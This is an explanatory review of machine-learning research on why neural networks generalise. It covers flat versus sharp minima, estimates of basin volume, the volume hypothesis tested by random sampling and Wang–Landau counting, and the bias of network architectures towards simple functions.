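To test this idea, Huang and colleagues designed a task whose natural solution is sharp, with rings of red and blue points that a simple circle could separate. The network consistently found the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When they narrowed the gap, the network instead drew boundaries around individual red points, keeping away from the more numerous blue ones. This suggests that training can favour wide margins even where they lead to worse generalisation.

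### Sharpness can change when the function does not

Rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. Dinh and colleagues used this in 2017 to construct very sharp networks that generalise well. In the two-weight example, where the network outputs $vwx$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ compute the same function, but the second minimum is 50 times as sharp. The same thing happens in a ReLU network if we multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10.

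Wu and colleagues reply that training starts near zero and usually ends at fairly small weights, so it rarely produces such lopsided networks. They prove that, in networks with one hidden layer and small weights, a small Hessian implies that the output changes slowly with the input. Another remedy is filter normalisation, which measures each movement of the weights relative to the norm of the filter it changes. Huang and colleagues used it when they plotted the loss around their good and bad minima, so differences in filter scale don't explain why the bad ones looked sharper.

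Wen and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy across a range of modern architectures and training settings. Wen and colleagues attribute this partly to sharp networks that generalise well. The finding makes sharpness less reliable for ranking ordinary solutions, but it doesn't contradict the large difference between ordinary and poisoned ones.

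### From width to volume

A small difference in the width of two basins becomes an enormous difference in volume when there are many weights. Huang and colleagues argue that the volume is what counts, because a search that starts at random is more likely to run into a large region than a small one. They define the basin as the points around a minimum where the training loss is below 0.1, and compute its volume as

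$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[r(\phi)^n\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights, $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and $r(\phi)$ is the distance from the minimum to the edge of the basin in direction $\phi$. In two dimensions the formula gives $\pi$ times the average squared radius. They made a Monte Carlo estimate of the average by measuring $r$ in 3,000 random directions and taking the mean of $r^n$.

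For SVHN, the good basins came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that finding a bad minimum by accident is nearly impossible.

The number of dimensions accounts for most of this figure. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 269,722 weights. If one basin of that network has a radius 10 percent smaller than another in every direction, its volume is smaller by a factor of

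$$0.9^{-269{,}722} \approx 10^{12{,}342}$$

If the SVHN network was the same size, a gap in volume of 10,000 orders of magnitude requires a difference in radius of only about 8 percent. In a basin shaped like a simple bowl, the average curvature at the bad minimum would then be only about 19 percent higher. The volumes thus contain much the same information as the radii, but they make small differences look enormous.

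### Can 3,000 directions measure a basin?

A sample of 3,000 directions is far too small to estimate the volume of a basin that is much longer in some directions than in others. The average of $r^n$ depends almost entirely on the largest radius in the sample, and the longest directions are so rare that the sample almost certainly misses them.

Scherlis and Belrose work this out for an ellipsoid, the shape of the basin when the loss is quadratic. In many dimensions, almost every random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so the measured radius is nearly always about the same. It satisfies

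$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{R_i^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the length of axis $i$ from the centre. The short axes dominate this average. The true volume, however, depends on the product of all the $R_i$, in which long and short axes count equally.

Suppose half of the ellipsoid's 269,722 semi-axes have length 1 and half have length 10. Random directions give a radius of about 1.41, but a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of 3.16. The typical volume estimate is therefore too small by about 95,000 orders of magnitude. Estimates from individual directions differ by only a few hundred orders of magnitude, so taking the largest of 3,000 raises the estimate by only about 500.

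An error this large could easily hide or reverse a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude if the good and bad basins have different shapes. If their shapes are similar, the errors largely cancel and the comparison holds. The estimates show that the bad basins are narrower in typical directions, but the ratio of the true volumes is unknown.

Fan and colleagues also point out that the method counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin, so it can miss parts of low-loss regions, which often curve. They add that the full region can have infinite volume, for instance if some weights don't affect the loss.

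Rescaling can also change the measured volume of a basin, although Fan and colleagues found an exception. In the two-weight example, the basin has the same measured area at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, because multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves areas unchanged. They were unsure whether this extends to larger networks, and in general it doesn't, because the layers have different numbers of weights. Their main MNIST network has about 201,000 weights and biases in its first layer and 33,000 weights in its second. Doubling the first group and halving the second doesn't change the function but multiplies the volume by about $10^{50{,}000}$. Fan and colleagues used filter normalisation, which removes this effect, in most of their measurements.

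### Better estimates

Scherlis and Belrose improved the method in two ways. First, they replaced ordinary volume, which can be infinite, with the probability that randomly drawn initial weights fall in the region. Second, they sampled more often in directions that are likely to be flat, then corrected the average for this uneven sampling. To find these directions in large networks, they used the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps.

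The estimates still tend to be too low, but they are very unlikely to be much too high. By a standard inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$. So if two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one. The new sampling gave clearly larger estimates than the old method. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing a network that behaves almost identically to it was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

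Unlike Huang and colleagues, they measured the region of weights that give predicted probabilities close to the trained network's, whether or not those predictions are correct. Defining the region this way makes it more compact and easier to measure, but less directly linked to training loss.

In Scherlis and Belrose's CIFAR-10 experiment, the poisoned network ended with a smaller region than the ordinary one under both sampling methods. Until it began to overfit, however, its region was larger, probably because the poison had slowed its learning and networks that have learned less tend to have larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

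### Small basins that generalise well

Fan and colleagues extended the poisoning experiments to 6,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding wrongly labelled examples almost always led to a smaller basin, even when they equalled only about 3 percent of the original training set. The exceptions were some CIFAR-10 runs with few wrongly labelled examples. Fan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to low test accuracy and measurement error. They used 500 directions, and runs with 50 showed the same trends.

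They then compared networks trained on small and large sets of correctly labelled data, measuring every basin on the loss for the small set. The network trained on the small set had the largest basin and the lowest test accuracy. In the earlier MNIST example, the network trained on all 60,000 digits had a smaller basin than the one trained on 60. The difference appeared in the average, smallest and largest radii, so a few unusual directions didn't cause it.

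Basins also shrank as the training set grew. In image classification, the largest measured radius fell by a roughly constant percentage for each tenfold increase in data:

| Network | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Fall in radius per tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.7% | 67.5% | 34% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.1% | 70.5% | 18% |
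| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 52.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 75.5% | 23.0% | 42% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | 88.2% | 63.9% | 58% |

For the fully connected MNIST network, a 34 percent fall in radius reduces the basin's volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude, more than four times the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues reported between good and bad minima. Yet test accuracy rises as the basins shrink, so basin size is useful only for comparing solutions on the same training set, and even then the best solution may have one of the smaller basins.

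Fan and colleagues think that most small basins are still bad. Poisoned examples shrank the basin more than the same number of correct ones, and on a fixed training set SAM found larger basins with somewhat better test accuracy. In their picture, a few excellent solutions and many more terrible ones all have small basins. Training misses both kinds and finds a large basin of moderate quality. More data then shrinks that basin faster than those of the better solutions, until one of the better solutions has the largest basin.

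Two of their tasks fit this picture less well. In swiss-roll classification and modular arithmetic with larger training sets, the minima that training found were sometimes smaller than those found with even more data. And when a network grokked modular arithmetic, its basin shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 epochs while its test accuracy rose substantially. Fan and colleagues suggest that many similar small basins may together occupy more space than a few large ones. That is possible, so measuring one basin at a time can't refute the idea that training favours volume.

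### What basin size can explain

Small basins are a plausible reason why ordinary training doesn't find poisoned minima. Huang and colleagues add that the choice of optimiser seems to matter less. They trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which didn't use gradients, and every resulting network generalised far better than their linear model. But this doesn't show that basin volume is the reason, since the methods might share some other bias, for example from starting with small weights.

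Scherlis and Belrose give an exact way to separate the two influences. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of low training loss, one with good test error and one with bad. The odds that training ends in $A$ rather than $B$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the probability that the initial weights already lie in a region, and $\bar f$ is the factor by which training raises that probability. The first term compares the sizes of the regions, and the second captures the entire effect of gradient descent. Basin size explains the outcome only if the first term is larger. Estimates of basin volume help estimate the first term, but none of these experiments measured the second.

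The chance of reaching a minimum depends on how many starting points lead there, including those outside its basin. The contribution from outside could be large, since training may reach even a narrow basin from a wide region. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of all the starting points that lead to a minimum directly. Wu and colleagues also based their explanation on starting points, but had to use the curvature at the minimum as a proxy.

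Basin size also doesn't explain why the large basins on a given training set belong to solutions that generalise. Wide margins partly explain this for image classifiers, but Wen and colleagues' memorising network shows that a minimum can be flat even when the network has learned no useful rule. The architecture and the data must fit each other well enough that useful rules occupy a large volume of weight space.

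## Does a randomly drawn network that fits the training data generalise?

A randomly drawn network that fits its training data usually does much better than chance on new data, but in most experiments it does worse than a well-trained one. Researchers draw such networks to test the volume hypothesis, which says that most of the weight space that fits the training data, by a wide margin, also generalises well. If this is true, a method with no preference among perfect fits will probably find one that generalises well, and we don't need a bias in gradient descent to explain why networks generalise.

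To state the hypothesis exactly, we need a rule for drawing random weights, because the whole weight space has infinite volume. One option is to draw each weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The hypothesis is then that

$$P\big(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{training error} = 0\big) \approx 1$$

for some low error $\varepsilon$. Much depends on how low. If $\varepsilon$ is the test error that SGD achieves, random fits are as good as trained networks. If $\varepsilon$ is only well below chance, random draws avoid the worst minima, but gradient descent may still account for much of a trained network's accuracy.

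The volume hypothesis concerns what share of all fitting weights, wherever they lie, generalise, not the size of one basin. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make this distinction in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* to separate their question from the basin measurements of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues.

### Guess and check

The most direct test is guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) treats this as sampling from a posterior distribution, here the original distribution of random weights restricted to networks that fit the training data. No draw depends on a gradient or an earlier draw, so the average test accuracy of the accepted networks depends only on the architecture, the data and the distribution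 of the weights.

The example with three weights shows how random fits can generalise. Suppose the prediction is the sign of $w \cdot x$, and both training inputs, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, belong to the positive class. We draw each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero. One third of all draws classify both inputs correctly. Of these, seven in eight also put the new input $(1,0,0)$ in the positive class, compared with half of all draws.

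When $n$ training inputs share the first feature and each has one feature of its own, a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of random draws fit them all, and only $1/2^{n+1}$ of those draws get the new input wrong. A large positive first weight makes all $n$ predictions correct, but a negative one works only if every other weight is positive and large enough to outweigh it. With 10 training inputs, one draw in 11 fits, and one in 2,048 of those is wrong on the new input. Gradient descent from zero always gets the new input right, because every step increases the first weight.

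If the training inputs have no feature in common, only one in $2^n$ randomly drawn networks fits the training data, and the networks that fit do no better than guessing on a new input.

### Why it works only for small training sets

A function that chose between two labels by tossing a coin would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, it would fit 30 examples once in $10^{30}$ tries. Random networks can do better than this, because

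$$\frac{P(\text{fit } n+1 \text{ examples})}{P(\text{fit } n \text{ examples})} = P\big(\text{next example correct} \;\big|\; \text{first } n \text{ correct}\big)$$

Averaged over possible next examples, the right-hand side is the test accuracy of guess and check. If random fits are 83 percent accurate, one more training example makes them about 1.2 times as rare, whereas it would make them twice as rare if their predictions were no better than coin tosses. Guess and check therefore needs fewer draws when random fits generalise well.

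The expected number of random draws needed to find a fit still grows exponentially with the number of training examples. At 75 percent accuracy, another 300 examples make a fit more than $10^{37}$ times as rare. Researchers have therefore used guess and check mainly on tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples.

### Is gradient descent's bias secondary?

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis after finding that guess and check performed about as well as SGD. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2 to 32 training examples. On MNIST, guess and check also did much better than linear models. Among random networks that fitted all the training data, wider ones and those with a lower training loss generalised better.

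For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best weights found so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve an existing network step by step, so they might have a bias of their own.

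They concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser and that the bias of SGD is secondary. But they compared random and trained networks only within narrow ranges of training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard length. According to their slides, SGD would do much better without the restriction on loss, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

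This restriction matters because the volume hypothesis is about all networks that fit the training data. If low-loss fits generalise well but make up a small share of the volume, random and trained networks could be equally accurate at the same loss, while SGD's advantage still came from an implicit bias towards low-loss fits.

Decision boundaries with large volumes in parameter space can still have undesirable properties. Chiang and colleagues show two boundaries whose volumes differ by more than four orders of magnitude, and ask whether image classifiers are easy to fool because the architecture gives more volume to less robust boundaries.

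Huang and colleagues had already argued that the optimiser matters less than the shape of the loss, because all 13 methods in their VGG-13 comparison easily beat the linear model. The methods included L-BFGS, which uses curvature as well as the gradient, and ProxProp, which chooses its steps by solving least-squares problems.

But the linear model is a weak baseline. All these methods also move gradually from a starting point to a fit, so they may share a bias that random draws lack. SGD trained both the ResNet-18 and the linear model to a perfect fit, so the large gap between them is better evidence that architecture matters.

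### Better starting weights for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that SGD had done poorly in the earlier comparison because its starting weights were too large. They repeated the experiment with eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that classified all 16 images correctly and tested them on 2,008 other images. SGD ran for 60 epochs with batches of two, a fixed learning rate, and no weight decay or augmentation.

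With starting weights between $-1$ and $1$, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy, while guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guess and check stayed about the same. Scaling a ReLU layer's weights changes the size of the network's scores but not which score is higher, so it does not affect guess and check.

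The usual method, Kaiming initialisation, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs. In the full-sized LeNet, weights between $-1$ and $1$ are two to seven times as large as Kaiming weights, depending on the layer. Over five layers, these factors multiply to about 1,100, so the network's output scores are very large. The loss and its gradient then almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images. Oversized starting weights caused a similar problem in Das and colleagues' experiments.

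So in this experiment the typical random fit has more than four times the test error of a properly trained network, though it still does far better than chance. Fits as good as those SGD finds must make up only a small share of the volume.

Peleg and Hein confirmed this by starting SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified the 16 images correctly, but their loss was not zero, so SGD could still change them. Almost all improved, and average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 percent.

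They also tested the claim that random and trained networks are equally accurate at the same loss. Properly initialised SGD usually reaches much lower losses than guess and check, so their ranges of loss hardly overlap. But after only one epoch, SGD's losses were in a similar range, and its networks were still more accurate than random ones with the same loss.

### How should we compare losses?

Comparisons at equal loss also depend on how we correct for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein instead use

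$$\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_z \lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the difference between the scores of the two classes and the denominator is the steepest slope of $g$ with respect to the input. If this is the true maximum over all inputs, the size of $\rho(x)$ is a lower limit on the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. In practice, they take the maximum over the training and test images, so the limit is only approximate.

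The product of norms can greatly overstate the slope in wide networks. For instance, a layer that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs has a norm of 10 but doesn't make the slope any steeper. At a fixed loss, random fits improve with width under Chiang and colleagues' correction but get worse under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy over all fits, which needs no correction.

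### Width and depth

Making the network wider improved SGD in every case Peleg and Hein tested, but the test accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, except for a slight early improvement in the LeNet on CIFAR-10. The chance of drawing a fit also stayed about the same, as we would expect from the formula linking it to test accuracy. They varied the MNIST LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights, and also tested a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

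They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. When they trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it fitted them all and generalised well, so good solutions existed even at that width.

Extra depth hurt guess and check in all three architectures, while SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Peleg and Hein conclude that the architecture causes the harm. This is convincing for random draws because they involve no training. A similar decline under SGD suggests the same cause but doesn't prove it. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect that deeper networks might do better with more data.

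The findings also held with 128 images of 0s and 7s, but they may not apply to every architecture. For matrix factorisation, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.

### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Guess and check can't handle larger training sets because nearly all the networks it draws fail to fit the data. Wang–Landau sampling avoids this by visiting rare networks as often as common ones. Physicists introduced it in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, and Pakman and colleagues use it to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

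Their networks have binary weights, each either $-1$ or $1$. The basic model has 75,958 of them, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks, or about $10^{22{,}866}$. The method divides these into cells according to their two accuracies. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every cell and a factor $f$ of about 2.718, then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few random weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
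2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\, g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the current estimates for the old and new cells. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by $f$, and count one visit to that cell.
4. When even the least visited cell has, say, 80 percent of the average number of visits, reset the counts and replace $f$ with its square root.

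To see why this works, suppose cell A contains 1,000 times as many networks as cell B. At first the two estimates are equal, so the walk spends nearly all its time in A, and A's estimate grows. Once A's estimate is 1,000 times B's, the walk accepts every proposed move from A to B but only one in 1,000 from B to A. The walk then visits both cells equally often, so equal visits indicate that the ratio of the estimates is right. Smaller values of $f$ make the estimates more precise.

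The method uses test accuracy only to sort the networks, so it doesn't favour those that generalise well. After the run, the cells with perfect training accuracy show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data. A randomly drawn one would very probably have a test accuracy close to that value.

### Low-loss networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the group that compared grokking to glass, had already used this approach in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) and reached a conclusion more favourable to the volume hypothesis. They treat each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as energy. They estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test performance, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces that combination. For larger networks, they use a version of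 the method that moves all the weights at once, as in a molecular simulation.

They then compared the most numerous networks at each training loss with networks that SGD had brought to the same loss:

| Task | Training examples | Weights and biases | Most numerous low-loss networks, compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals of points | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much more accurate in all eight experiments |
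| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST | 250 | 362 | Generally more accurate |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | More accurate |
| Electronic properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |

In the polymer task, they kept a pretrained language model fixed and varied only the small network that turned its output into a prediction.

The method passed two checks. At high training loss, the most numerous networks did no better than guessing, as expected. On MNIST, a separate simulation at low temperature slowly approached the test accuracy that the entropy estimates had predicted.

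The advantage over ordinary training shrank as networks became wider. In a regression task with 250 training points, Yang and colleagues tested widths of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units, and the advantage disappeared at 1,000, where the network had over a million weights. They used Adam for ordinary training in this test because SGD did much worse, so the size of the advantage depends on the competing optimiser. They saw the same trend with width on the house, MNIST and polymer tasks.

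This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD more than it helps random draws. The two studies still disagree about which method is better in small networks, perhaps partly because they count different sets of networks. Guess and check accepts any network with zero training error, even if its decision boundary almost touches the training examples. Yang and colleagues count networks that have a low training loss and whose weights are all at most $2/\sqrt{W}$ in size, where $W$ is the width. Under this limit, a network can't reduce its loss just by enlarging its weights, so it may need wider margins to reach a low loss. Chiang and colleagues also found that random fits with a lower loss generalised better.

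### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues propose that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. Guess and check had covered only a few dozen examples, so they used Wang–Landau sampling to study 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the basic model, the most common test accuracy among random fits compares with gradient descent as follows:

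| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. A deeper model and a wider one gave broadly similar results. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows.

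The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 images. Full-batch gradient descent's advantage shrank in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but SGD's advantage grew slightly in three. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes it look smaller as both methods approach 100 percent accuracy. On MNIST, the basic model's random fits made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

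The number of training examples can't be the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues trained their MNIST network on only 250 images, yet its most numerous low-loss states generalised better than SGD's solutions. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues' random fits were 11.7 points less accurate than SGD's. Their basic model had about 200 times as many weights as Yang and colleagues' network, so the size of the network relative to the data may matter more than the number of examples. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random fits were one or two points more accurate in the wider model in most cases.

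The test accuracies of random fits also became less spread out as the training set grew, and their distribution fell off rapidly on both sides of the peak. With 600 MNIST images, a random fit would therefore almost always have a test accuracy near 75 percent, and fits that do no better than chance should be extremely rare. Fits at the 88.5 percent that gradient descent reached should also be very rare. For this network, the architecture and the data could be enough to explain why training avoids the worst minima, but not why gradient descent does better than a typical random fit.

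These experiments are still far from ordinary training. Six hundred images are 1 percent of the full MNIST training set, and the longest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues adapted Adam to train binary networks, so the results may not carry over to networks whose weights can take any value. They say they wanted to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a basic explanation at all. Whether a fit generalises depends on the correct labels for new data, which the training set alone doesn't determine. In the three-weight example, seven-eighths of the random fits put $(1,0,0)$ in the positive class. If its correct label were negative, all of those fits would misclassify it. They therefore attribute the large volume of good fits to architectural bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions.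 This bias helps only when the true rule is also simple.

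## Why would most fitting weights compute simple functions?

A network usually has far more ways to compute a simple function than a complicated one, so randomly drawn weights compute simple functions more often. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function they compute. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, and rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can too.

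Unused units are what favour simple functions. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A network with one input, two ReLU units and no biases is small enough to count:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_2x)$$

If each weight is $-1$, 0 or 1, the 81 possible settings compute only 13 functions. Of these settings, 29 compute the zero function. Ten settings compute each of the four functions that need one unit, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, because either unit can compute the function while the other computes zero in any of five ways. Only one or two settings compute each of the eight functions that need both units.

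Suppose the network must output 1 at $x=1$. Three functions fit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $|x|$ and the straight line $x$. Of the 14 weight settings that fit, 10 compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This architecture needs two units to make the straight line, even though most people would call the line simpler. Fitting weights tend to compute functions that are simple for the architecture, and these may not suit the task.

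### How strong is the preference?

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the preference in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, we would not expect to see any of them twice. Instead, the probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to

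$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

The most common function therefore appears in about 1 percent of draws. If the formula holds for all the functions, the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely, but 10 billion draws are enough to confirm the formula only for the most common functions. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which describes repetitive strings briefly. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

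A theorem from algorithmic information theory helps explain this pattern. Under certain conditions, including that the map itself has a short description,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the map. Roughly, we can describe a common function briefly by giving its place in a list ordered by probability, so a function with no short description can't be common. But this is only an upper limit. A map that made every function equally rare would also satisfy it, so Valle Pérez and colleagues needed the measurements to show that networks do have a preference.

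They found the same tendency in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Counting is infeasible at that size, so they used a Gaussian process to estimate each labelling's probability. This works because a random network's outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution as its layers become infinitely wide. The more likely labellings came from networks with fewer photographs close to a decision boundary.

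### Why a weaker preference isn't enough

The preference for simple functions has to be very strong because there are so many complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, note that the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability were instead $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

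Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions in ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks used the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between $-1$ and 1. With large enough weights, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, random networks were spread nearly evenly across complexity levels. With a standard deviation of 8, most random networks computed complex functions, although each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

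They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. For simple target functions, the network with larger weights made many more test errors, although both fitted their training data perfectly. A learner that picks at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. For very complex targets, all three did badly.

Test error on images also rose with both the scale of the initial weights and the number of layers, in experiments with 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence about the map from weights to functions, because large initial weights also affect training. In ReLU networks, the scale hardly changes the preference for simple functions, yet oversized initial weights still lead gradient descent to worse solutions. Part of the rise in the tanh networks' test error may also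 come from this effect on training.

### Which parts of the architecture create it?

Not every architecture prefers simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluated untrained networks with two inputs on a grid of points, so that each function became a greyscale image. They measured complexity by how much of the image consisted of rapid variation, and checked the results with polynomials and with compression. These are the main effects:

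| Component | Complexity of the functions that random networks compute |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU, which resemble ReLU | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size | No longer depends on weight scale |
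| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Low at any depth, for all activations |
| Gating, which multiplies units' outputs together | Higher, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No change |

They also built a network with no preference for simple functions. It adds up sine waves of every frequency with random strengths, and its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they describe it as practically useless because it lacks that preference. When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiment with this network, the random fits no longer generalised. Changing the loss function instead of the network did not have this effect.

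A preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. Teney and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the sum of several whole numbers, taken modulo $M$, fell in the lower half of the range. As $M$ falls from 10 to 7 to 4, the correct answer alternates faster. A ReLU network generalised only for $M=10$, though it could also fit the training data perfectly for the other two values. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of each activation, and the faster-changing versions needed larger multipliers. Other activations failed whatever the multiplier, so a suitable level of complexity isn't enough.

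In another test, both the shape of a digit and a coloured band beside it predicted the training target. Networks with the strongest bias toward simplicity relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias learned more about the digit.

Most of these experiments used small networks, but the bias toward simple functions also appears in GPT-2, an early large language model. With random weights, GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. Replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex.

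### The same optimiser with a different architecture

Architecture also strongly affects test accuracy after training. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 92 percent test accuracy and their linear model reached 49 percent. Both were trained with SGD, and the linear model had slightly more weights (298,369), so neither the optimiser nor the number of weights can explain the gap.

A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner helps it recognise the same edge elsewhere. The linear model has separate weights for each pixel and pair of pixels, so it has to learn the edge separately at each position.

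But the comparison doesn't show whether the ResNet's good solutions fill more of its weight space, because an optimiser's implicit bias also depends on the architecture. In matrix factorisation, for example, writing a table as a product of two matrices changes which solution gradient descent finds. To separate the two explanations, we need to compare trained networks with randomly chosen networks of the same architecture that also fit the data.

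### Does SGD find functions as often as random draws do?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made that comparison one function at a time. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several two-class tasks, including classifying images and film reviews, and stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to every test example. They compared how often training found each function with a Gaussian-process estimate of how often randomly drawn weights that fit the training data would compute it.

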